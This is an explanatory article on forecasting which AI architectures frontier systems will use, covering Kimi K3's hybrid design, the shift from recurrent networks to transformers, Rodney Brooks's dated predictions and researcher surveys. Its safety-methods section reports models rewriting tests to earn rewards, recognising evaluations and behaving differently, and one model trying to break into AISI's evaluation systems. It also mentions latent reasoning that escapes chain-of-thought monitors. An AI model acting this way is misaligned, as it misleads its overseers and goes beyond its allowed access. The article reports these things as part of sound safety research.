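# Forecasting which AI architectures will be deployed, and what safety research should do about it

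## What an AI architecture is and why safety research depends on it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Much of this research develops methods for testing systems for dangerous behaviour, examining their internal workings, training them to behave well, and monitoring them while they work. Most of these methods suit some kinds of AI system better than others, and some apply to only one kind. They can also take years to develop. A researcher who starts on a method today is therefore betting, often without noticing, on what the leading AI systems will look like when the method is ready.

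Architecture forecasting means predicting which designs developers will use in frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given date. Engineers often use "architecture" to mean only the layout of the neural network, the mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) at the core of a modern AI system. Safety researchers need a broader definition because two systems with identical networks can pose quite different problems if their developers trained them differently or gave them different tools. This broader definition has three levels: the network, the way developers train it, and the software around it.

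### One system at three levels

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 is a good example because Moonshot published both its parameters and a description of its design, while the makers of the strongest closed models disclose much less. K3 is slightly behind the frontier. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), places it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ahead of every other model in the comparison.

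The model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a network with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the layers in order. Full attention, the mechanism that defines a transformer, is used in 24 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, a related mechanism that requires less computation, which makes K3 a hybrid model. All but one of the layers also use 896 small sub-networks known as experts. A router picks 16 of them for each token, so the model uses only 104 billion parameters per token.

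Moonshot first trained the model to imitate text, as is usual, and then trained it by trial and reward on general, coding and agentic tasks. (An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input at each step.) *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, reports that this second stage ran inside 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers where the model could run commands without affecting anything outside. The surrounding software is a program such as Kimi Code, which runs in a terminal and connects the model to a user's files and commands.

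The levels interact, so a choice about training can in effect become a requirement on the surrounding software. Moonshot trained K3 with the model's earlier reasoning always in its context, and warns on the launch page that output "may become highly unstable" if the software doesn't pass that reasoning back to it.

### How the parts work

A recurrent network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. At each step, it combines its memory with the new token to compute an updated memory, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the token at step t, h_t is the memory after that step, and f is a function learned in training. The best-known type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds learned gates that control how much old memory to keep and how much of the new token to let in. Because the memory never grows, the thousandth token takes no more computation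 to process than the tenth. But anything the network needs from page one when it reaches page forty must still be in that small memory. In the classic designs, each step must also wait for the previous one to finish, which makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

In a transformer, an attention layer compares each token in a text with every earlier one, weights each earlier token by how well it matches, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, side by side. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the computer can process all positions in parallel. The drawback is the number of comparisons, roughly n²/2 for n tokens. That is half a million for a text of 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for the million tokens that K3 accepts.

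*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) attributes the transformer's near-total replacement of RNNs in language processing to long-distance connections and parallel training, and identifies its weakness as computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this growth by returning to a fixed-size memory. In K3, as codepointer describes it, this memory is a single 128-by-128 grid of numbers, whereas full attention would keep an entry for every token. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model Solar Open 2, which uses a similar mix of layers, handles long texts with about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-attention design.

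Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a reward instead of examples to imitate, so nobody has to supply a correct solution. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check scores each attempt, perhaps 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

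Many tasks, such as giving a tactful answer, can't be checked automatically. For these, developers use learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then run RL with the reward model's score in place of a human verdict. The training therefore optimises for a prediction of human judgement, and that prediction can be wrong.

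A trained language model on its own only turns text into more text. Scaffolding is the program that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model's output contains a command, such as one to search a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

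Some scaffolds are very simple. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of 642 programming tasks, includes a trial of K3 and two other open models under three scaffolds. One of them, mini-swe-agent, offered only a command line and killed any command after 30 seconds, while the others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, against 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. But K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task under mini-swe-agent, compared with 1.3 million under one of the richer scaffolds. Scaffolding seems to have mattered more for older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on software tasks depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5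 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. These figures cover few models and more than one benchmark, so they are at best weak evidence of a trend. Even when the scaffold adds little to the success rate, it determines what an agent can access, which matters a good deal for safety.

### How safety methods lean on a design

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, depends on the network's architecture. One of its best-known findings is the induction head, a mechanism that completes repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, two attention heads working in sequence make "B" the likely continuation (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). It is not obvious how this explanation would apply to a network without attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the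 field, finds that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods mostly on transformers. Even many current transformers are difficult to study with these methods because they contain experts. A standard technique is to alter an internal value partway through the network and see how the output changes. In a network with experts, the alteration may also change which experts the router picks later, making it hard to separate the direct effect from the effect of the rerouting.

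How much of the toolkit survives a change of network is partly an empirical matter. Paulo and colleagues took three tools from transformer research and tried them on Mamba and RWKV, two modern RNN designs:

- The tuned lens, which reads off a network's provisional guess at the next token after each layer, worked much as it does in transformers. It needs only a running total to which each layer adds its contribution, and both kinds of network have one.
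- Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, could still pick out the correct answer after the researchers had trained the model to give false ones in certain contexts.
- Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the internal values to push behaviour one way, was weaker. It moved the probability of a target behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model of about 3 billion parameters, against 0.2 in a comparable transformer.

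*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adds initial evidence that tools for tracing whole circuits also work on Mamba, though the model it studied had only 370 million parameters. A safety result's transfer is the share of its value that remains when a different architecture is used. On this evidence, transfer for interpretability is well above zero and varies from tool to tool.

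Other methods rely on models writing down their reasoning. K3 always writes intermediate steps in ordinary text before it answers, and a human or a second AI system can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that "think" in human language as an unusual opportunity, but warns that it may be fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might erode, and reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that they disagreed on whether latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers and leaves no text to read, will replace written reasoning. Oversight could also weaken gradually. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some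 architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down.

Research on reward gaming depends on the training level. If a developer rewards a coding model whenever the tests pass, the model can earn the reward by rewriting the tests. Researchers study how often this happens and how to catch it. A system trained only to imitate text would have no reward to game, although it might copy cheating from its examples. Similar behaviour appears outside training. In one cyber evaluation, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. This incident alone does not show that training by reward caused the behaviour. However, Kimi does attribute K3's tendency to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks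 in its training.

Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs avoid most of these dependencies. A tester can enter hostile prompts and record the harmful answers without knowing whether an LSTM, a transformer or something new produced them. Such tests are a hedge against unexpected architectures, but they reveal less. Barez and colleagues give the example of a tester who discovers that threatening a model with deletion gets it to provide bomb-making instructions. The tester learns that the safeguard failed, but not which component was responsible or how to repair it.

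The independence is not complete either. AISI finds that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use. Tests of agents also depend on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, with wide margins of error. At the low end, changing only the scaffold could easily change which model ranks first.

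### What makes a forecast scoreable

Nobody could mark the forecast "AI will move beyond the transformer" right or wrong, because readers can disagree about what counts as a transformer. In K3, for example, about three quarters of the layers use linear attention and the rest use full attention. One reader will say K3 has moved beyond the transformer, and another will call it a more efficient transformer.

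A scoreable forecast names a technique, sets a date, fixes a rule for borderline cases in advance and states a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 15% probability that on 31 December 2028 the top model on a named public ranking will contain no full-attention layers. If a model like K3 were at the top, the forecast would resolve as no. The rule also has to cover the possibility that the company behind the top model never describes its network. The forecaster can name a judge, or agree to void the question if no reliable description appears.

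With those pieces in place, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

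Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p = q. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% can expect 0.21, but stating 95% to sound decisive raises that to 0.27. A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. Major changes of architecture are rare, which makes long track records hard to build.

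Whether a technique will work, whether leading developers will adopt it, and when they will do so are separate questions. Even a well-worded forecast can mislead a reader who mistakes an answer to one for an answer to another. Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024 that Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent designs, performed about as well as transformers of equal size. Recurrent designs therefore worked at a few billion parameters, but it remained unclear whether they would work at a thousand times that size, or whether companies with chips, software and staff suited to transformers would find it worthwhile to switch.

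Suppose a forecaster gives a technique a 90% chance of working at full scale, a 40% chance that leading developers adopt it if it works, and a 50% chance that they do so before 2029 if they ever do. The chance that frontier systems use it by then is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%. A safety researcher would overprepare if they heard only the 90%, but might drop the subject if they heard only the 18%. There is still a 36% chance that the technique is adopted eventually, and the safety work for it may need those extra years.

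## The move from recurrent networks to transformers

A June 2017 paper on translation introduced the transformer, and by 2020 the largest language models were based on it. It is probably the most important change in network architecture since the current wave of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) began around 2012, so it is a good first test of how far ahead people can forecast such changes.

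### What researchers expected from recurrent networks

In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published a translation system made of two LSTMs. One read the source sentence into a fixed-size memory, and the other wrote the translation from that memory. Long sentences were hard to fit into that memory. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the writing network look back at the source sentence and weight its words by their relevance to the next word of the translation. This was already attention, but it supplemented a recurrent network.

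Yann LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, reviewed the field in *Nature* in 2015. They predicted that RNN systems for understanding sentences and documents would get much better once they learned to attend to one part at a time. They identified the right mechanism but expected it to work inside an RNN. Most work over the next two years modified attention or applied it to new tasks, according to the survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022).

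Researchers knew that step-by-step processing made recurrent networks slow to train. Several groups were trying to get around this, mostly with convolutional networks such as Google DeepMind's ByteNet (2016) and Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017). Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions and can process all positions at once. In early 2017, convolution would have been a reasonable guess for what might displace the LSTM in translation.

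Even the transformer's inventors had worked on other architectures. Noam Shazeer had helped write a 2016 paper on the limits of recurrent language models, and Łukasz Kaiser had worked on a convolutional alternative. Work on LSTMs also continued after the transformer appeared. In July 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom reported that carefully tuned ordinary LSTMs beat several newer designs at language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. They did not test the transformer, but their result gave researchers good reason to doubt claims that a new network had overtaken the LSTM.

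### What the transformer paper reported

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described recurrent networks as "firmly established" in language modelling and translation, but built a network without recurrence. They trained it on two standard translation datasets, one with about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and the other with 36 million English-French pairs.

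The table compares their results with those of the strongest earlier single models. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human reference translations, and higher is better. Training compute is given in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations.

| Model | Main design | English-German BLEU | Training cost | English-French BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
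| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | Recurrent, with experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The claim in "Attention Is All You Need" of better translation with a fraction of the training compute holds up, with some qualifications. On English-French, the big transformer beat every earlier single model, and it used about a fifth of the compute of the least compute-intensive one that scored close to it. On English-German, it used as much compute as the recurrent GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. The smaller base model beat every earlier English-German system, including combinations of several models, with about a third of ConvS2S's compute, but it scored lowest on English-French. The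 paper also gives two English-French scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and the table and 41.0 in the text. Either would beat the earlier single models, but only the higher one beats the best earlier combination, which scored 41.29.

"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the transformer on one task besides translation: parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A small transformer did well with little tuning, scoring 91.3 when trained only on the standard dataset of about 40,000 sentences. A recurrent design built for grammar reached 91.7 in one version and 93.3 in another.

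The paper contains no results on general language modelling and no forecast of what would happen with a thousand times more computing. Vaswani and colleagues trained the big model, which had 213 million parameters, in three and a half days on eight chips. They noted that larger models did better, but the range of sizes they tested now looks tiny. They planned to try images, audio and video, to restrict attention to nearby positions for long inputs, and to generate output less sequentially. A reader could have concluded that the transformer was the best translation network available without suspecting that it would become the basis of general-purpose AI.

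### From translation to general language models

Early descriptions of the transformer concentrated on speed. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes it as more parallel and faster to train, with good results on tasks from translation to parsing. This survey was first posted two months after the transformer paper, though the passage may come from a later revision. In early 2018, the most prominent general-purpose language network, ELMo, was still an LSTM. Its developers trained it on a large body of text, and other researchers then used its internal values as a starting point for their own tasks.

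OpenAI's GPT-1 followed in June 2018. It used only the half of the transformer that generates text, had about 117 million parameters, and was trained to predict the next token in a collection of books before further training on particular tasks. When its developers replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score across their tasks fell by 5.6 points. Google's BERT, released that October with up to 340 million parameters, used the half that processes input text and was trained to fill in missing words. Within months, much of academic language research was using it. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), another survey, rates such transformer models as more powerful than their LSTM-based predecessor.

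From that point, the main change was size. GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 (May 2020) had 175 billion, roughly 1,500 times as many as GPT-1, and could attempt a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

A forecast of this kind has to separate three questions, and their answers came at different times. Vaswani and colleagues showed in June 2017 that the transformer worked. Language researchers adopted it during 2018 and 2019. Frontier systems that would concern a safety researcher came in 2020, and the public noticed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

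### Rodney Brooks's prediction

On 1 January 2018, soon after the transformer appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list of forecasts with dates attached. Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wanted to cool what he saw as excessive hype. He predicted the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it, that "there are already published papers about it", and that earlier claims to the title would come to nothing.

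The forecast looked doubtful for a while. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) named transformers among the candidates but thought them "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". He wrote that all the candidates seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if nothing else turned up he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade on this prediction". A year later, his guess was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

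He then changed his mind because of ChatGPT. Brooks (2024) declared his prediction correct, identifying large language models as the next big thing and *Attention Is All You Need* as the paper that already existed, but admitted he had been lucky on both counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented this as one of his successes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answered "No and yes" to whether he had seen language models coming, and wrote, "I had no idea it would be LLMs." His later retellings also make the prediction slightly more specific than the original. He wrote of published papers in 2018, but by 2026 he wrote of the key paper.

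Language models are deep learning, so they arguably can't be the next big thing beyond it. Brooks's remarks from 2022 support this objection, since he was ready to mark himself down for exactly this outcome. But he had clarified the prediction in the comments under the original post. A reader he addressed as Yann argued that the general idea of deep learning, adjusting networks of simple parts step by step to reduce their errors, would not go away. Brooks agreed, and explained that he had meant the hype would move on, and that applicants to graduate schools would soon mention some new "poster child" more often than deep learning. Language models fit that reading reasonably well, although he seems to have expected the hype to leave deep learning for something else, and it instead settled on one kind of deep learning and grew.

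The forecast has arguably come true about what attracts attention and is fashionable, but so far not about technology. It still has until the end of 2027, although *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) treats every prediction dated before 2030 as settled. Brooks could have avoided this dispute by giving, along with the dates, a probability and a rule for deciding what counts as "beyond" deep learning. Without them, no one can give the forecast a Brier score.

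Brooks's forecast holds up best on the delay, since more than five years passed between the transformer paper and general recognition of its importance. He says he was forecasting how fast ideas, hype and deployment move, based on what he had seen of earlier fashions in AI. But this is less useful for planning safety research than it sounds, because the forecast doesn't help identify the winner, which by his own account was one of hundreds or thousands of projects already under way. Relying on the date could even have done harm, because a safety researcher who waited for general agreement in 2023 would have started three years after GPT-3.

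### Why small experiments understated the gain

The transformer was hard to pick out as the winner partly because its advantage is much smaller in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. It uses the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to match an older one. If an LSTM trained with 100 units of compute predicts text as well as a transformer trained with 10, the gain is 10.

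The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and the transformers between 1.6 and 29 million. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training) at 11 model sizes for each kind of network, so that poor tuning wouldn't skew the comparison. They used single-layer LSTMs because these did better than two-layer ones at every size they tried. They then recorded the lowest loss that each kind of network reached for a given amount of computing. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It can't fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable, and the researchers put the floor for their dataset at 1.9. The reducible loss is the amount above that floor.

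At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer. At 2.5, which takes a better model, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. The last figure isn't a direct continuation of the others, because it is for an early style of transformer that split computing between model size and data in a way researchers later found wasteful, but the gain still grows greatly with scale.

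Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose that reducible loss falls with computing C as aC^(−α) for the old method and as bC^(−β) for the new one. The exponents α and β set how quickly each method improves, and a and b set where the curves start. To match the old method at budget C, the new method needs a budget C′ such that

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The gain is the old budget divided by the new one:

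C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C and never levels off.

Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. That sounds like a small difference, but 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in computing multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9. With their fitted starting values, the formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 26 at 10¹⁸ and 94 at 10²⁰. (The published exponents are rounded, so these figures match the reported gains only approximately.)

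Most other improvements did not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues built a second transformer without four refinements introduced after 2017, and its exponent was almost the same, at 0.089, so the refinements helped by a roughly constant factor at every size. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

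This makes forecasting harder, because the changes that matter most at large scale can look ordinary in the experiments that most researchers can afford. A new method could even be worse at small scale. The two curves cross where the gain equals 1, at C = (b/a)^(1/(β−α)). For the LSTM and the transformer, the fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOPs, which is about a second of computation on one of the chips that Vaswani and colleagues used, so nobody would have noticed the crossing. But if some future design crossed over at 10²² FLOPs, it would look worse in every comparison in an academic laboratory, and only a company that could afford larger experiments would see its advantage.

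### How far to trust the extrapolation

The estimate for 2023 assumes a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷, so the estimate depends on the curves holding over a further factor of about 100,000. The budget comes from the trend across notable models in general and is below the frontier. GPT-3 had already used more than twenty times as much in 2020.

Small errors in the exponents become very large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered, including the transformer, add up to a gain of 3,360 by 2023. When they changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Making the same change in a way that also alters the predictions inside the measured range gave totals from 17 to 2.16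 million. The figure of 352 is therefore best read as "probably in the hundreds".

Uneven tuning may also have affected the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. Their models also read only 128 tokens at a time. This probably favours the LSTM, because it excludes the long texts on which a fixed-size memory should perform worst, but the experiment can't confirm this.

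It seems fairly secure that the transformer's gain grows with scale, but its size at today's budgets is much less certain. Earlier estimates, made by different methods at roughly comparable scales, were 60 times and between 20 and 50 times, not far from 77. A 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

### What a careful forecaster could have known in 2018

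At the start of 2018, hardware was one strong clue that a forecaster could use without any scaling experiment. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the chips and software of their day, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her examples. Their main algorithms existed for decades before researchers began running them on graphics chips, which were made for video games but happened to be good at the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need.

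The transformer's parallel training suited those chips, unlike the LSTM's step-by-step processing. Anyone could have seen this in June 2017 from a table in "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.), which also shows that attention takes less computation than recurrence on short texts. For a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work grows as n²d in an attention layer and as nd² in a recurrent layer. With d at 512, as in the base transformer, a sentence of 51 tokens takes about a tenth as much work with attention. Attention takes more work only when the text has more than d tokens, and in 2017 few people were translating anything longer than a sentence at a time.

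Compute-equivalent gain omits almost all of this benefit because it counts operations, not the time they take. An LSTM that performed as well as a transformer with the same number of operations would still have left expensive chips idle. So the practical case for switching was stronger than the figure of 77 suggests, and it grew stronger as chips became more parallel.

Hardware alone would not have led a forecaster to the transformer, because convolutional networks also run in parallel. But they lack a direct connection between distant positions. The number of operations needed to relate two words grows linearly with the distance between them in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet, but stays constant in a transformer. Of the designs compared in "Attention Is All You Need", only unrestricted attention both ran in parallel and connected distant positions directly. Google had also released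 the code, which removed a common obstacle to adoption.

There were also good reasons for doubt. Nobody had published a strong general language model built this way, and Melis and colleagues had just shown how often apparent progress over the LSTM was due to tuning. The best evidence on scaling came from Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, who reported in December 2017 that changing the network moved the error curve up or down but hardly altered its slope. Taken at face value, that result wrongly suggested that the transformer's advantage would stay about the same size as models grew.

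A team in 2018 could have run a direct test. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Those experiments benefited from later knowledge about how to tune and scale these models, so the 2018 team would have got a rougher answer. It might still have noticed that the two slopes were different, which is more informative than a comparison at any single size. Anyone who wants to judge a possible successor to the transformer can run the same test today.

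On this evidence, a probability of around 30% seems defensible for a forecast at the start of 2018 that transformers would be the main network in frontier language systems by the end of 2022. That forecast would have received a poor Brier score of 0.49. By the end of 2018, GPT-1's direct comparison against an LSTM and BERT's success were both public, so 80% would have been reasonable, for a score of 0.04.

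Even the better forecast covers only the network's architecture. GPT-1 and BERT were both transformers, but only GPT-1 generated text, and in 2018 BERT looked more successful. A safety researcher who bet on transformers at the end of 2018, 17 months before GPT-3, could have begun studying attention heads with some confidence, but would have had much less basis for preparing for systems that hold conversations, write programs or follow instructions. Those abilities depended on how developers would train the network and what they would connect it to.

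## The 2022 and 2025 surveys of AI researchers

Brooks was only one forecaster and could have been right by luck. A survey of several hundred researchers should be better evidence of what a field expects, and two large ones came at useful times. The first closed in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second appeared in March 2025, soon after developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

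### Who answered in 2022

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, were unusually well placed to judge language models. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report the results of their NLP Community Metasurvey in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The survey targeted the 6,323 people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in the target group. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of the group.

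The team recruited through the ACL's mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels, personal emails to prolific authors, and flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. They also promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. Of the respondents, 37% came through Twitter, 73% were academics, and 22% worked in industry. People from the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members.

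Respondents read a statement and chose from "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". There was no neutral option, but they could call the statement ill-posed or say they knew too little. They then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five 20-point percentage ranges. The second question lets readers compare the field's actual views with its members' impressions of those views. A safety researcher who learns about the field from talks and social media mostly hears those impressions.

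Four of the statements were about technique:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 31–38% |
| Strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 32–39% |
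| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42–49% |

(The last three guesses are ranges because Michael and colleagues say only that respondents guessed 12 to 19 points too low.)

The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Some of it may be an artefact because, as Michael and colleagues point out, people who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%. But that can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure, which were well below the true figure of exactly 50%. Respondents also guessed that 58% of their colleagues thought the field too focused on scale, when 72% did. So they do seem to have overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling.

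### The 2022 answers against the systems of late 2026

The scaling statement can't be scored yet, and perhaps never will be. It allows for any computing and data "that could come to exist this century", so its deadline is 2100. It also depends on which techniques counted as established in mid-2022. Today's frontier systems are still large neural networks that developers first train to predict text, which favours the 17%. But developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and tools, which favours the other 83%. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, was about five months old when the survey closed, so readers will disagree about whether it was established. The cleanest test would be to spend a 2026 budget on 2022 methods alone, but no company has a reason to do that.

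The evidence gives much less support to the statement about linguistic structure, by which the survey meant things like word senses, grammatical trees and graphs of meaning. Kimi K3's published design includes no such component, yet systems like it translate, summarise, answer questions and hold conversations, which were the central problems of NLP. Still, the statement isn't strictly false. It says that structure will be necessary for *some* important problem, so refuting it would mean solving every important problem without structure. Proving it would be just as hard. If a system with built-in grammar solved a stubborn problem, that wouldn't show that the grammar was necessary, because another system might later solve the same problem without it.

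Much the same is true of expert-designed inductive biases, which are constraints built into a network so that it learns some patterns more readily than others. The survey's examples were universal grammar, symbolic systems and "cognitively-inspired computational primitives". The last is loose enough that it could arguably include attention, but attention was already standard in 2022 and the question was clearly about something more. The trend since then has gone against the 51%.

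The statement about 2030 is the best forecast of the four because it has a date and a countable set of systems. It lacks a rule for what counts as "clear" inspiration, so someone will have to judge the outcome in 2031. Michael and colleagues were surprised that 61% agreed, since they thought even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't qualify. The systems of late 2026 don't obviously qualify either, though someone could argue that reinforcement learning counts because it borrowed from the psychology of animal learning.

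Each of these percentages is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not a probability that the statement is true, so none of them can be used to calculate a Brier score. If 17% agreed, everyone who disagreed might have put the chance at 45%, or at 1%.

If 83% of respondents rejected the scaling statement and only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary, then at least a third rejected both ideas. They expected the field to need something new other than linguistic structure, which is roughly what happened. But none of the survey's statements covered what the new thing would be, such as training language models with reinforcement learning, connecting them to tools or having them reason in writing.

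An older survey did offer a list of techniques. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reposts a study that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, and 32.5% chose methods still completely unknown. Neural networks, hardware and data drove the next decade's progress, but each got fewer votes than cognitive science. Respondents in 2022 leaned the same way, despite ten years of evidence for the other three.

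### The AAAI survey of 2025

The report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) covers all of AI, not only language. A panel of 24 senior researchers, including Brooks, produced it between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses. Of these, 67% came from academia and 19% from corporate research, and 53% of all responses came from North America.

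The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

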